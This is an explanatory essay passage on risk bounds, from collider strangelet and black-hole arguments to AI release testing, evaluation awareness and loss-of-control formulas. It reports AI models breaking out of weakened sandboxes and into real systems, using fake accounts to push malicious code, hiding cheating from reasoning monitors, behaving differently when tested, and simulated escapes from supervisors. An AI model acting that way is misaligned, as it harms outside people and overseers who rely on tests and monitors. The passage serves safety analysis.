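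They therefore turned to natural head-on collisions, which occasionally happen in space between two cosmic rays of similar energy. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star, and would then consume the star in something like a supernova. Fewer than about five stars explode per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were raising that rate by half. This gave a limit of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years of RHIC. In the most pessimistic case they considered, in which a strangelet took about a trillion years to consume a star, the limit was a hundred times weaker.

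Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was wrong, because their upper limit on the risk adds up to one over that period, so their result allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth. He also multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the Brookhaven limits (10⁻⁵) to 60,000.

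The supernova record would also be irrelevant if a strangelet lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, which is long enough to come to rest in matter near the collider, but decayed long before any gas cloud became a star. Jaffe and colleagues discussed this possibility and conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They thought the necessary assumptions contrived, and relied instead on the theoretical case that dangerous strangelets almost certainly don't exist and that RHIC couldn't make them if they did. Kent agreed, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that the loopholes didn't weaken this theoretical case.

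Dar and colleagues also considered the LHC, whose heavy-ion runs would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays become rapidly rarer as energy rises, so the natural record contains far fewer comparable collisions, and the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000. For ten years of running, this raises the limit on the risk from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to roughly one in a thousand. They advised CERN to find better limits or to rely more on theory.

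### Black holes that would pass through the Earth

The same difference in speed weakened the argument about black holes. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at almost the speed of light, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. So even if the Earth had survived many fast black holes, that wouldn't show that a slow one was safe.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) worked through the problem in detail in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Electrically charged black holes pose no difficulty, because matter slows them as it slows any charged particle, and the Earth or (for heavier ones) the Sun would stop them. The Sun should therefore have collected many of them, and it has survived. A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity, so it would hit something perhaps once while passing through the Earth, and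 the Sun could not stop it either. Physicists know of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but fails to evaporate, but Giddings and Mangano assumed this could happen and looked for denser bodies that might stop one.

White dwarfs (the burnt-out cores of stars like the Sun) and neutron stars are dense enough to trap black holes made by cosmic rays. How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance over which the hypothetical extra dimensions strengthen its gravity. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two across), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be very old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies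 in every case. The calculations use pessimistic assumptions at each step, with the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star.

Many dense stars have strong magnetic fields, which drain energy from incoming cosmic rays before they reach the surface, so the physicists had to pick out white dwarfs with weak fields, some more than a billion years old. Nearly all neutron stars have fields that are too strong, so the physicists considered those with a companion star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would fly on into the neutron star unaffected by the field.

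The repaired argument looks convincing, but it is harder to follow. Anybody can follow "the planet still exists", while the repaired version needs the composition of cosmic rays, the ages and magnetic fields of particular stars, and a theory of how black holes grow in several kinds of matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats the change of argument itself as a reason for courts to look harder.

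### What survivors cannot observe

The other condition was that people could see a past disaster. This condition fails for anything that destroys the Earth, because nobody would be left to see it. Everyone who looks back at the Earth's history finds that it has survived, whether the danger was tiny or enormous. This effect, called *observation selection*, makes the Earth's own survival much weaker evidence than the zero-event bound assumes.

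Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote the proposal for provably safe AI, took up the problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They observed that the Earth could have survived this long even if vacuum decay wiped out a typical neighbourhood of the universe every 10,000 years. The Earth would just have been extremely lucky, and it could soon be destroyed.

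For strangelets and black holes, the remedy is to look at objects other than the Earth. If Mars had turned into a black hole, people would still be here to notice, since its gravity would keep pulling on the other planets. The same is true of distant planets and old stars, which is another reason to prefer white dwarfs to the Earth as evidence. This remedy doesn't work for vacuum decay, which spreads at the speed of light, so the first sign of it would arrive together with the destruction.

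Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes often destroyed regions of space, few regions would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time by the chance, e^(−t/τ), that a region survives until time t, where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ were less than about 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. Because natural collisions should trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

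Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* identified a mistake in the original short version of the paper. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to reach a given age as one that formed early, so the formation date gives no information about the rate. The argument works only for a hazard that also destroys places where planets have yet to form, as vacuum decay does. The longer version of the paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes, uses the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, because the Brookhaven report supported only a factor of ten under its more cautious assumptions, so the argument still holds for vacuum decay but with a weaker number.

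### Looking for a natural record of AI

Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that become possible only after somebody invents a technology, and AI seems to be a clear case. But their list of natural hazards includes annihilation by "a hostile space-colonizing robot race", which suggests one place to look for evidence about AI risk.

Astronomers have seen no sign of machines spreading from star to star. If other civilisations had often built AI that escaped their control and expanded, we might expect to see some evidence of it by now. But nobody knows how many civilisations have built AI, and if none have, N is zero and there is no bound. Machines that killed their makers but did not expand would leave nothing visible from Earth. Machines that spread at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after we could first see them, so observation selection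 is a problem again, much as it is for vacuum decay. The Earth's formation date does not help either, since, as Kent remarked, such robots would more likely go to existing planets than wait for new ones to form. The lack of visible expansion is some evidence against machines that expand, but little evidence about whether their makers stayed in control, because a well-behaved AI might expand too.

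AI developers can also look at the record of models already released. Companies have released increasingly capable models for years, and none has ended civilisation. Suppose a model has completed a billion tasks without a catastrophe. By the zero-event bound, the chance of a catastrophe is below three in a billion per task. That bound holds only if the model, the tasks and the conditions stay the same, so it doesn't cover the next model.

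If the chance of disaster changes from trial to trial, from p₁ to p₂ and so on, the chance of a clean record is about e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)). A clean record then shows that the *sum* of the past chances was probably less than 3. It places no limit on the next chance unless there is reason to think the next trial is no more dangerous than the earlier ones. The physicists had such a reason, because most of their natural trials were more violent than anything in the machine. An AI developer's past trials, however, involved weaker models than the one it has to judge. A model that couldn't plan an attack on a power grid wouldn't have carried one out, whatever it was inclined to do, so its clean record places no limit on the risk from a model that can.

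The number of trials can also be misleading. A billion tasks done by one model all use the same weights. If those weights contain a flaw that shows only when the model gets an unusual opportunity, the relevant number of trials is how many times that opportunity has come up, which may be zero.

### Species, states and inventions

Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of past events that the new event plausibly belongs to, and take the frequency in that set as a first guess. Freitas-Groff's 2023 paper *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies this method to superhuman AI. Its estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes it uses and how it combines them.

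The class with the most weight is the arrival of an unusually intelligent species, a common analogy in arguments about AI. Around half of the large animal species alive when humans spread across the world went extinct soon afterwards. Because the record includes these extinctions, it can't yield a zero-event bound, and it is unclear how many trials it contains. Freitas-Groff also divides the human figure of 50% by eight, reasoning that there are eight species of great ape and the others have not caused any extinctions, which gives about 6%. If all primates count as newly intelligent, the divisor is about 450 and the estimate falls to about 0.1%.

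An AI might take over land and resources without regard for people, as people did without regard for mammoths. One large difference is that people design AI systems and can test them first, which mammoths could not do with humans. However, a system that improves itself could pull ahead of people much faster than people pulled ahead of mammoths.

Corporations and states are a more reassuring comparison. They combine many minds and can do things that no individual can, so in a sense they are already superhuman agents, and humanity has survived thousands of them. But they depend on people. A company needs its staff alive and willing to work, its decisions take as long as people need to discuss them, and its employees can refuse an order or tell the newspapers. An AI system that could run without people would lack these restraints, so humanity's survival alongside corporations and states is poor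 evidence about such a system. Freitas-Groff uses this class only to estimate how much an AI might control, not the chance of extinction. On the paper's measures, governments and corporations hold between about 5% and 50% of resources. Combining this with other classes gives a prior of 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control, far higher than the chance of extinction.

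The closest parallel to the cosmic-ray argument is the record of past inventions that people feared, none of which has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption under which, after N such inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is ½/(N + 1). That gives about 0.6% for a list of roughly eighty inventions and about 6% for a list of seven broad categories. The paper also calculates how high the extinction rate would have to be to make such a record less than 1% likely. The rate is about 5.5% for the longer list and 49% for the shorter one, so a record of seven can't exclude a danger of nearly one in two. The physicists had far more trials to draw on, since cosmic rays had provided 10²² on the Earth alone.

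Even eighty may make the record look better than it is. The record can include only inventions that humanity survived, and deciding which of them count as "threatening" is subjective. A dynamo and an engineered virus also can't be treated as samples from the same population, as two protons of the same energy can.

Freitas-Groff also tried other classes. Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and biological attacks, gave an estimate of at most about 0.06% over fifty years. That may be too low for AI, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something that is trying to. Incidents with current AI systems gave an estimate of up to 0.1%, based on an extrapolation the paper calls tenuous.

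A common complaint about this method is that each side picks the reference class that suits it, so the disagreement remains. The range of results, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, lends the complaint some support. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows what one has to believe to get a high or low number, and offers the figures as a starting point for adjustment. That is a fair reply, but a starting point is much weaker than a limit. If an argument about how AI works persuades someone that the danger is 50%, nothing in the reference classes contradicts that estimate in the way that the existence of old white dwarfs contradicts a theory of dangerous black holes.

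### The best case for a weak limit

The record refutes the view that releasing any general-purpose AI model would quickly be fatal. It also gives a developer some grounds for leaving an existing model in service, if people keep using it in much the same way. But after N safe tasks the upper bound on the risk per task is 3/N, so a billion safe tasks still leave room for up to three expected disasters in the next billion. The LHC's limits were small only because nature had made so many more collisions than the LHC ever would. AI use has been growing, so the tasks still to come may well outnumber those already done.

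A developer could try to extend the old model's record to a new model by showing that the new one is at most a hundred times as dangerous per task. The limit of three in a billion would then become three in ten million, which is weak but still informative. Dar and colleagues did something similar when they extended their limit from RHIC to the LHC. They could calculate how much the limit weakened because they knew how quickly cosmic rays become rarer as energy increases. But nobody has measured how danger rises with an AI model's capability. If models improve in small steps, the factor might be modest, and this is probably the best argument for taking small steps. If a dangerous ability appears all at once, the old record contains no trials of it and so provides no limit to extend.

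A catastrophe from misuse requires a person who attempts one, so the record of past attacks is a further source of evidence. Freitas-Groff uses counts of about one biological attack a year by terrorists and about six by armies in the past two centuries. Few people seem to want to kill on a vast scale, and a better model would not obviously increase their number, although some who now think it hopeless might try. Past attacks are therefore a fair guide to how many attackers there will be, but a poor guide to how much an AI model could help them. For loss of control, they are not a guide even to the number of attempts, because the AI itself would be making them.

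## Testing AI models instead of calculating

A developer with no theory of the danger and no evidence about it from nature can still experiment on the model. Before a release, its staff measure what the model can do, watch how it behaves in staged situations, and look for warning signs in its internal workings. They usually let some outsiders test it too. The results are the main evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

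### What a model can do

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a task that a dangerous model could do, and a low score is reassuring. If a model can't help with a biological weapon even when skilled people try hard to make it, its motives and its users' motives matter much less. The physicists also tried to show that something couldn't happen at all, so a low score is the closest thing in AI testing to their arguments.

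AI models now rarely get low scores on computer security tests. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, on 1,829 previously published software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5. Anthropic can hardly argue after this result that the model lacks the skill to attack computer systems, so it relies on controlling access instead. The public gets Fable 5.2, a version with filters that block high-risk security work and most biology research, and organisations have to apply for Mythos.

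In biology, the safety argument still rests partly on what the model can't do. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which people used the model on one of two demanding projects, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

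Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it, and doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in advance. The Brookhaven committee didn't name an acceptable risk either, but its preferred upper limits on the actual risk were so small that this hardly mattered. The omission matters more when scores rise with each model, because a company that hasn't set a threshold score beforehand can keep deciding that the latest score falls just short.

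A low score shows that the testers failed with the methods and time they had. Outside testers help because they bring other methods and have less reason to hope for a particular answer. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures AI abilities, tested Mythos 5.2 on tasks that included speeding up the training of a small language model. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, a judgement based partly on what Anthropic had told it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years when it wrote its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If several teams get the same low score, it is less likely to result from one team's mistake, though they could all have missed the same technique.

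### What a model tends to do

Once a model can do harm, the risk depends on whether it would. Testers put the model in a situation where misbehaving would be easy or useful and record what it does.

For one such test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain the model while it works. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line. This is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but only in one kind of behaviour in one kind of setting. The 3.1% shows that the tendency is still there, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because the testers had made it easier than usual.

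Broader tests cover more situations in less depth. For Claude Mythos Preview, an even earlier model, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that model's system card. In these audits, one AI model probes another, and a third scores the transcript. A good score means the tested model rarely misbehaved in the situations somebody thought to include.

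Mythos 5 shows how much depends on those situations. When Anthropic launched the model, its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions), similar to that of an older model. In late June 2026, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the system card's summary from "low" to "very low". In July, UK AISI gave the model a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

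Nine in 43 is 21%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even 11% is hard to reconcile with "very low" unless rates from one set of situations are a poor guide to rates in another, which seems to be the right explanation. Both results could be accurate, and a developer who had only the first could not have derived the second from it. By November Anthropic rated the risk from its newest model as low, a step worse than its June rating of Mythos 5.

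### A million clean trials

Suppose a developer wanted to show, by testing alone, that a model's failure rate was below Compton's threshold of three in a million. With 95% confidence and no failures, the zero-event bound is 3/N, so

N = 3 / 0.000003 = 1,000,000

A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 1.6 million. By comparison, an audit of 2,300 sessions with no serious failure would put the rate below about 0.13%, or one in 770. If the two sessions for each scenario were nearly identical, the number of separate trials would be closer to 1,150 and the limit would double.

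A large company could run a million sessions, but it would be harder to make the trials independent and representative of the situations the model will actually meet. Incidents at Anthropic show how much representativeness matters. During hacking tests built by an outside partner, Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it, and in a few cases they broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. After a fourth turned up in transcripts that the first scan had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

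Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about two in 100,000. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. The second rate makes the models look about 2,500 times safer, although they behaved no differently. It is lower because most of the added transcripts gave them no opportunity to break into anything. Even the first rate may understate the risk, since some of the 141,000 runs may not have had a connection. A failure rate for an AI model needs to be reported with the number of trials that gave the model a real chance to fail.

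Compton's threshold of three in a million also can't be compared directly with a test result, because it applied to the whole danger from the bomb, while a test measures failures per task. A popular model may do a billion tasks, and at three failures per million tasks, it would fail 3,000 times. Keeping the chance of even one failure in a billion tasks to three in a million would require a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per task. Showing that a model meets that rate would take 10¹⁵ trials without a failure, which is more than any developer will ever run.

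Most failures wouldn't be catastrophes. Testers can't run a catastrophe as a trial, so they count possible early steps towards one, such as leaving a sandbox or deceiving a supervisor. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance of the early step multiplied by the chance that it leads to disaster. Testing can measure the first of these, but people have to rely on judgement for the second.

A developer can try to reduce the number of trials needed by relying on several barriers. Suppose a disaster requires the model to attempt something terrible, a monitoring system to miss it, and the containment to fail. Showing that each of these has a chance of at most one in 100 takes only about 300 clean trials. The chance of all three together is then at most one in a million, but only if the three events are independent. Unlike a fatigued aircraft part, a model trying to cause harm might wait until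 the monitoring was weak.

The main argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure but uses verbal probabilities instead of numbers. The report rates severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and rates it only "somewhat likely" that the company's protections would prevent catastrophic harm from a model misaligned in this way. The "very unlikely" rating rests on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how the company trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each ground alone supports at most "unlikely", and that some support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they wouldn't all mislead in the same way. But a model that had learned to look well behaved could mislead the company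 on at least two of them, past experience and the tests.

### Tests that the model recognises

A nitrogen nucleus reacts the same way whether or not anybody is measuring it, but AI models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

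This needn't spoil a test, because a model that notices a situation looks artificial might still act exactly as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks Claude to do so in its published guidelines. But a model might instead behave well only because it recognises the test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers returned to the hacking exercise, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test.

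The Los Alamos physicists dealt with an unknown quantity by assuming the worst about it. Doing the same here means assuming that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of trials, only the other 4% provide any information, and the million clean trials needed become 25 million. A measured failure rate of 3.1% would mean that the model failed in nearly 78% of the trials in which it suspected nothing. (The two percentages come from different tests, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.) The true figure is probably far lower. But the ignition paper still found the atmosphere safe in its worst case, whereas the worst case here leaves almost no evidence that the model is safe.

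Interpretability helps somewhat, because researchers can study a model's internal activity directly instead of taking its words at face value. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the behavioural audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures from the system card and complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's choices, or by how much.

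The complaint is fair. The 43% would hardly matter if awareness of being tested made the model slightly more polite, but the audit would be close to worthless if that awareness stopped the model from doing something terrible. Comparing the model's behaviour on otherwise similar tests that it does and doesn't recognise would help to separate these cases. A clean interpretability check shows only that the tools found no sign of trouble.

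Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the hacking exercise inside a simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it thought the people were simulated. The model often claimed in its written reasoning that its targets weren't real, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. So a developer should give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

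Testers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed how training can make that reasoning less informative. They had a second model read the reasoning of a model being trained on programming tasks, and the second model caught many attempts to cheat. When they penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had greatly improved. The researchers advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' reasoning.

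More generally, a developer who trains a model on the signs that testers look for may remove the signs without removing the behaviour. This problem seems to be growing across the industry. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

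### The comparison with aircraft and rockets

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that AI companies fall far short of serious engineering. Their main comparison is with American air traffic control, which handles more than 44,000 flights a day with about one fatal accident a year. The report on a single accident can run to nearly 200 pages. In one case, investigators traced an engine failure to a fatigue crack in fan blade No. 13, checked the blade's alloy against the specification, and compared its 32,636 cycles of use with the age at which similar blades had cracked. Their other example is NASA, which requires that a crewed launch have at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing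 the crew, all of whom are volunteers.

In their view, people who run such projects know in detail what is happening inside their systems, investigate every failure, and treat small oddities as warnings, while AI companies grow their models without understanding them and respond to warning signs with cheerful reassurance.

Engineers who understand a system can judge its risk from few trials. NASA would need about 810 launches without a death to confirm by flying alone that it meets its risk limit, several times as many crewed launches as it has ever made. Its engineers instead estimate the risk from tests of the parts and knowledge of how the parts work together. People who understand metal fatigue can likewise examine a couple of dozen cracked blades and decide when to inspect the rest. AI developers understand their systems much less well, so they need far more trials than they can run.

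Yudkowsky and Soares are too kind to the older projects, though. They count the Manhattan Project among those whose staff knew exactly what was going on inside their systems, but its physicists had never measured how readily nitrogen fuses. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights. The people working on the older projects still had an advantage, because they often knew which quantities they were ignorant about.

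The charge that AI companies don't investigate their failures has held up less well. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts and UK AISI's reconstruction of the hacking exercise are the sort of work that Yudkowsky and Soares admire in crash investigators. But the results are less satisfying than tracing an engine failure to a cracked fan blade. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in its models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those tendencies still need explaining, and Anthropic seems to agree, since it wrote that lasting progress also requires understanding how misalignment arises. It added that earlier system cards had described both tendencies, so testing had found the problem and the company had not fixed it in time.

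### Learning from smaller failures

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a lot of safe engineering began without much understanding. Steam engines ran for more than a century before physicists worked out a theory of heat, and boilers became safer largely because engineers learned from the ones that exploded. Doctors used anaesthetics long before anyone could explain how they worked. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a general version of this reply, which he considers the best one available to sceptics. It is that people mostly allow new technology and deal with problems as they appear, and that for every failure like leaded petrol there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

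Nielsen expects this to work well for AI in the short term but doubts it will keep working, because it assumes that AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off and claimed to speak as an expert in explosives. Trial and error also requires failures that people survive, such as boiler explosions, which always left other engineers to write better rules.

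AI developers have one advantage over the Trinity physicists, who could not test atmospheric ignition on a small scale. The physicists would have learned almost nothing from a smaller bomb, because they calculated that the burning could start only in a hot region more than 50 metres in radius. An AI developer can start with a small model in a closed environment, then try a larger one, then let a few hundred people use it, and can stop at each stage. Anthropic's practice of keeping Mythos for vetted organisations while the public uses Fable is one such step. If dangerous tendencies grow gradually, some of them should show up while they are still easy to correct, as Mythos 5's did in the hacking exercise. That episode gave some strangers a bad experience and led to changes at both Anthropic and UK AISI.

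Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity gets "one real shot". Every graded test involves a model that people can still control, and the first model that could overpower them will be in a situation that none of the tests reproduced. The strength of this objection depends on how smoothly behaviour changes as models improve, which nobody knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among its limitations.

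The tests can also become dangerous. After the hacking incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest security evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered how it designed the evaluations. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tighter containment makes the tests safer but may make them less like real use, and so easier for a model to recognise as tests.

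## One test against years of deployment

The Trinity test showed within moments that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The result also applied to later bombs of about the same size, because they exploded in the same air. Only a much more powerful weapon could raise the question again.

The LHC spread its risk over many years, but its collisions were all of a known kind. CERN knew roughly how many there would be, and the 2008 review covered the highest energy CERN planned to reach. The physicists could therefore put an upper bound on the total risk before the machine started.

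An AI developer can't do this, because the risk returns with every stronger model and nobody knows how many there will be. The risk also grows as people use a model more. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and if someone steals the weights, the copies can multiply where the company can't see them. The number of decisions grows too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A company that did this would repeatedly face a judgement like the one before Trinity.

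### The chance of staying in control

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a simple formula for a repeated risk of this kind. Suppose that people have to bring a new superhuman system under control at regular intervals, that each attempt has the same chance p of failing, and that any failure is permanent. The chance that they are still in control after n attempts is

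(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls to one half after a number of attempts called the half-life:

half-life = ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, that is about 0.69/p. Multiplying by the time between attempts gives the half-life in years.

At p = 10%, the half-life is about 6.6 attempts. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, the chance that people had lost control would reach 50% after a little over three years. At three in a million, Compton's reported threshold, the half-life is about 231,000 attempts, or more than 100,000 years at the same pace. (Engels and colleagues quote the threshold as three in 100,000, which gives about 23,000 attempts.) Someone might accept a 10% risk once for a large enough benefit, but after 20 such risks the chance of still being in control is 12%.

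The formula is also a reason to go slowly. Doubling the time between attempts doubles the half-life in years, even if nobody uses the extra time to make the next attempt safer. Halving p has about the same effect. Engels and colleagues suggest that wise policy could make attempts much less frequent.

The researchers also tried to measure how often control might fail, using games in which one AI model supervises another. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and its supervisor looks for it. In another, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the supervisor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. The researchers rated the models the way chess players are rated, then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, a gap that in chess means about ten wins for every loss. The estimates ranged from 9.4%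 in the escape game to 51.7% in a debate game, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Even at the highest estimate, the half-life would be about one attempt.

That is not a forecast, because the researchers had told the models to misbehave. They also concede that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. Their games are a first attempt at a method for measuring p, and the method would need far more realistic tests before anyone could base a decision on its results.

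### If the chance changes

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for each one. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. OpenAI gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. From one generation to the next, p could rise if new abilities bring new ways to fail, or fall if safety methods improve.

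The long-run risk depends heavily on whether p rises or falls with each generation. If p starts at 1% and doubles each generation, the chance of still being in control is below half after six generations. If p starts at 10% and halves each time, that chance levels off at about 81%. A developer with a fairly high risk today but rapidly improving methods could therefore be in a better position than one with a low but growing risk.

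The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is a subtler problem. Suppose someone puts p at 10% because they see a 50% chance that present methods work perfectly and a 50% chance that the methods have a basic flaw, which would cause a 20% chance of failure on each attempt. The first attempt still has a 10% chance of failing. But the chance of still being in control after 20 attempts is about 51%, compared with 12% under the formula, because there is a 50% chance that the methods work and there was never any danger. Ten safe attempts in a row would also reduce the probability of the flaw from 50% to about 10%, provided that the flaw was just as likely to show itself in the earlier, weaker models.

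Personal estimates of AI risk probably contain much of this uncertainty. People who say 10% are often unsure whether the problem is hard, and they usually mean the total risk over many years. Compounding such an estimate over n attempts would count the same danger repeatedly. The half-life of 6.6 attempts therefore applies only for someone who believes that each new generation brings a separate 10% risk.

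One failure can also make later failures more likely. In the scheme Engels and colleagues study, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. If an untrustworthy model passes, it supervises its successor, so a single mistake could undermine every later check. The researchers acknowledge that real failures might compound in this way or partly cancel out.

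### Losing control without a decisive failure

The formula counts distinct attempts that either succeed or fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any such attempt, even if AI improved smoothly and no system ever plotted against anyone.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. The more important reason, in their view, is that these institutions can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for around 60% of national income and consumer spending for around 70%.

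If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could also change as AI systems keep people company and produce more of what they read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit to influence politicians and public opinion.

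In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich, perhaps richer than now, but their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In the more severe one, people eventually struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

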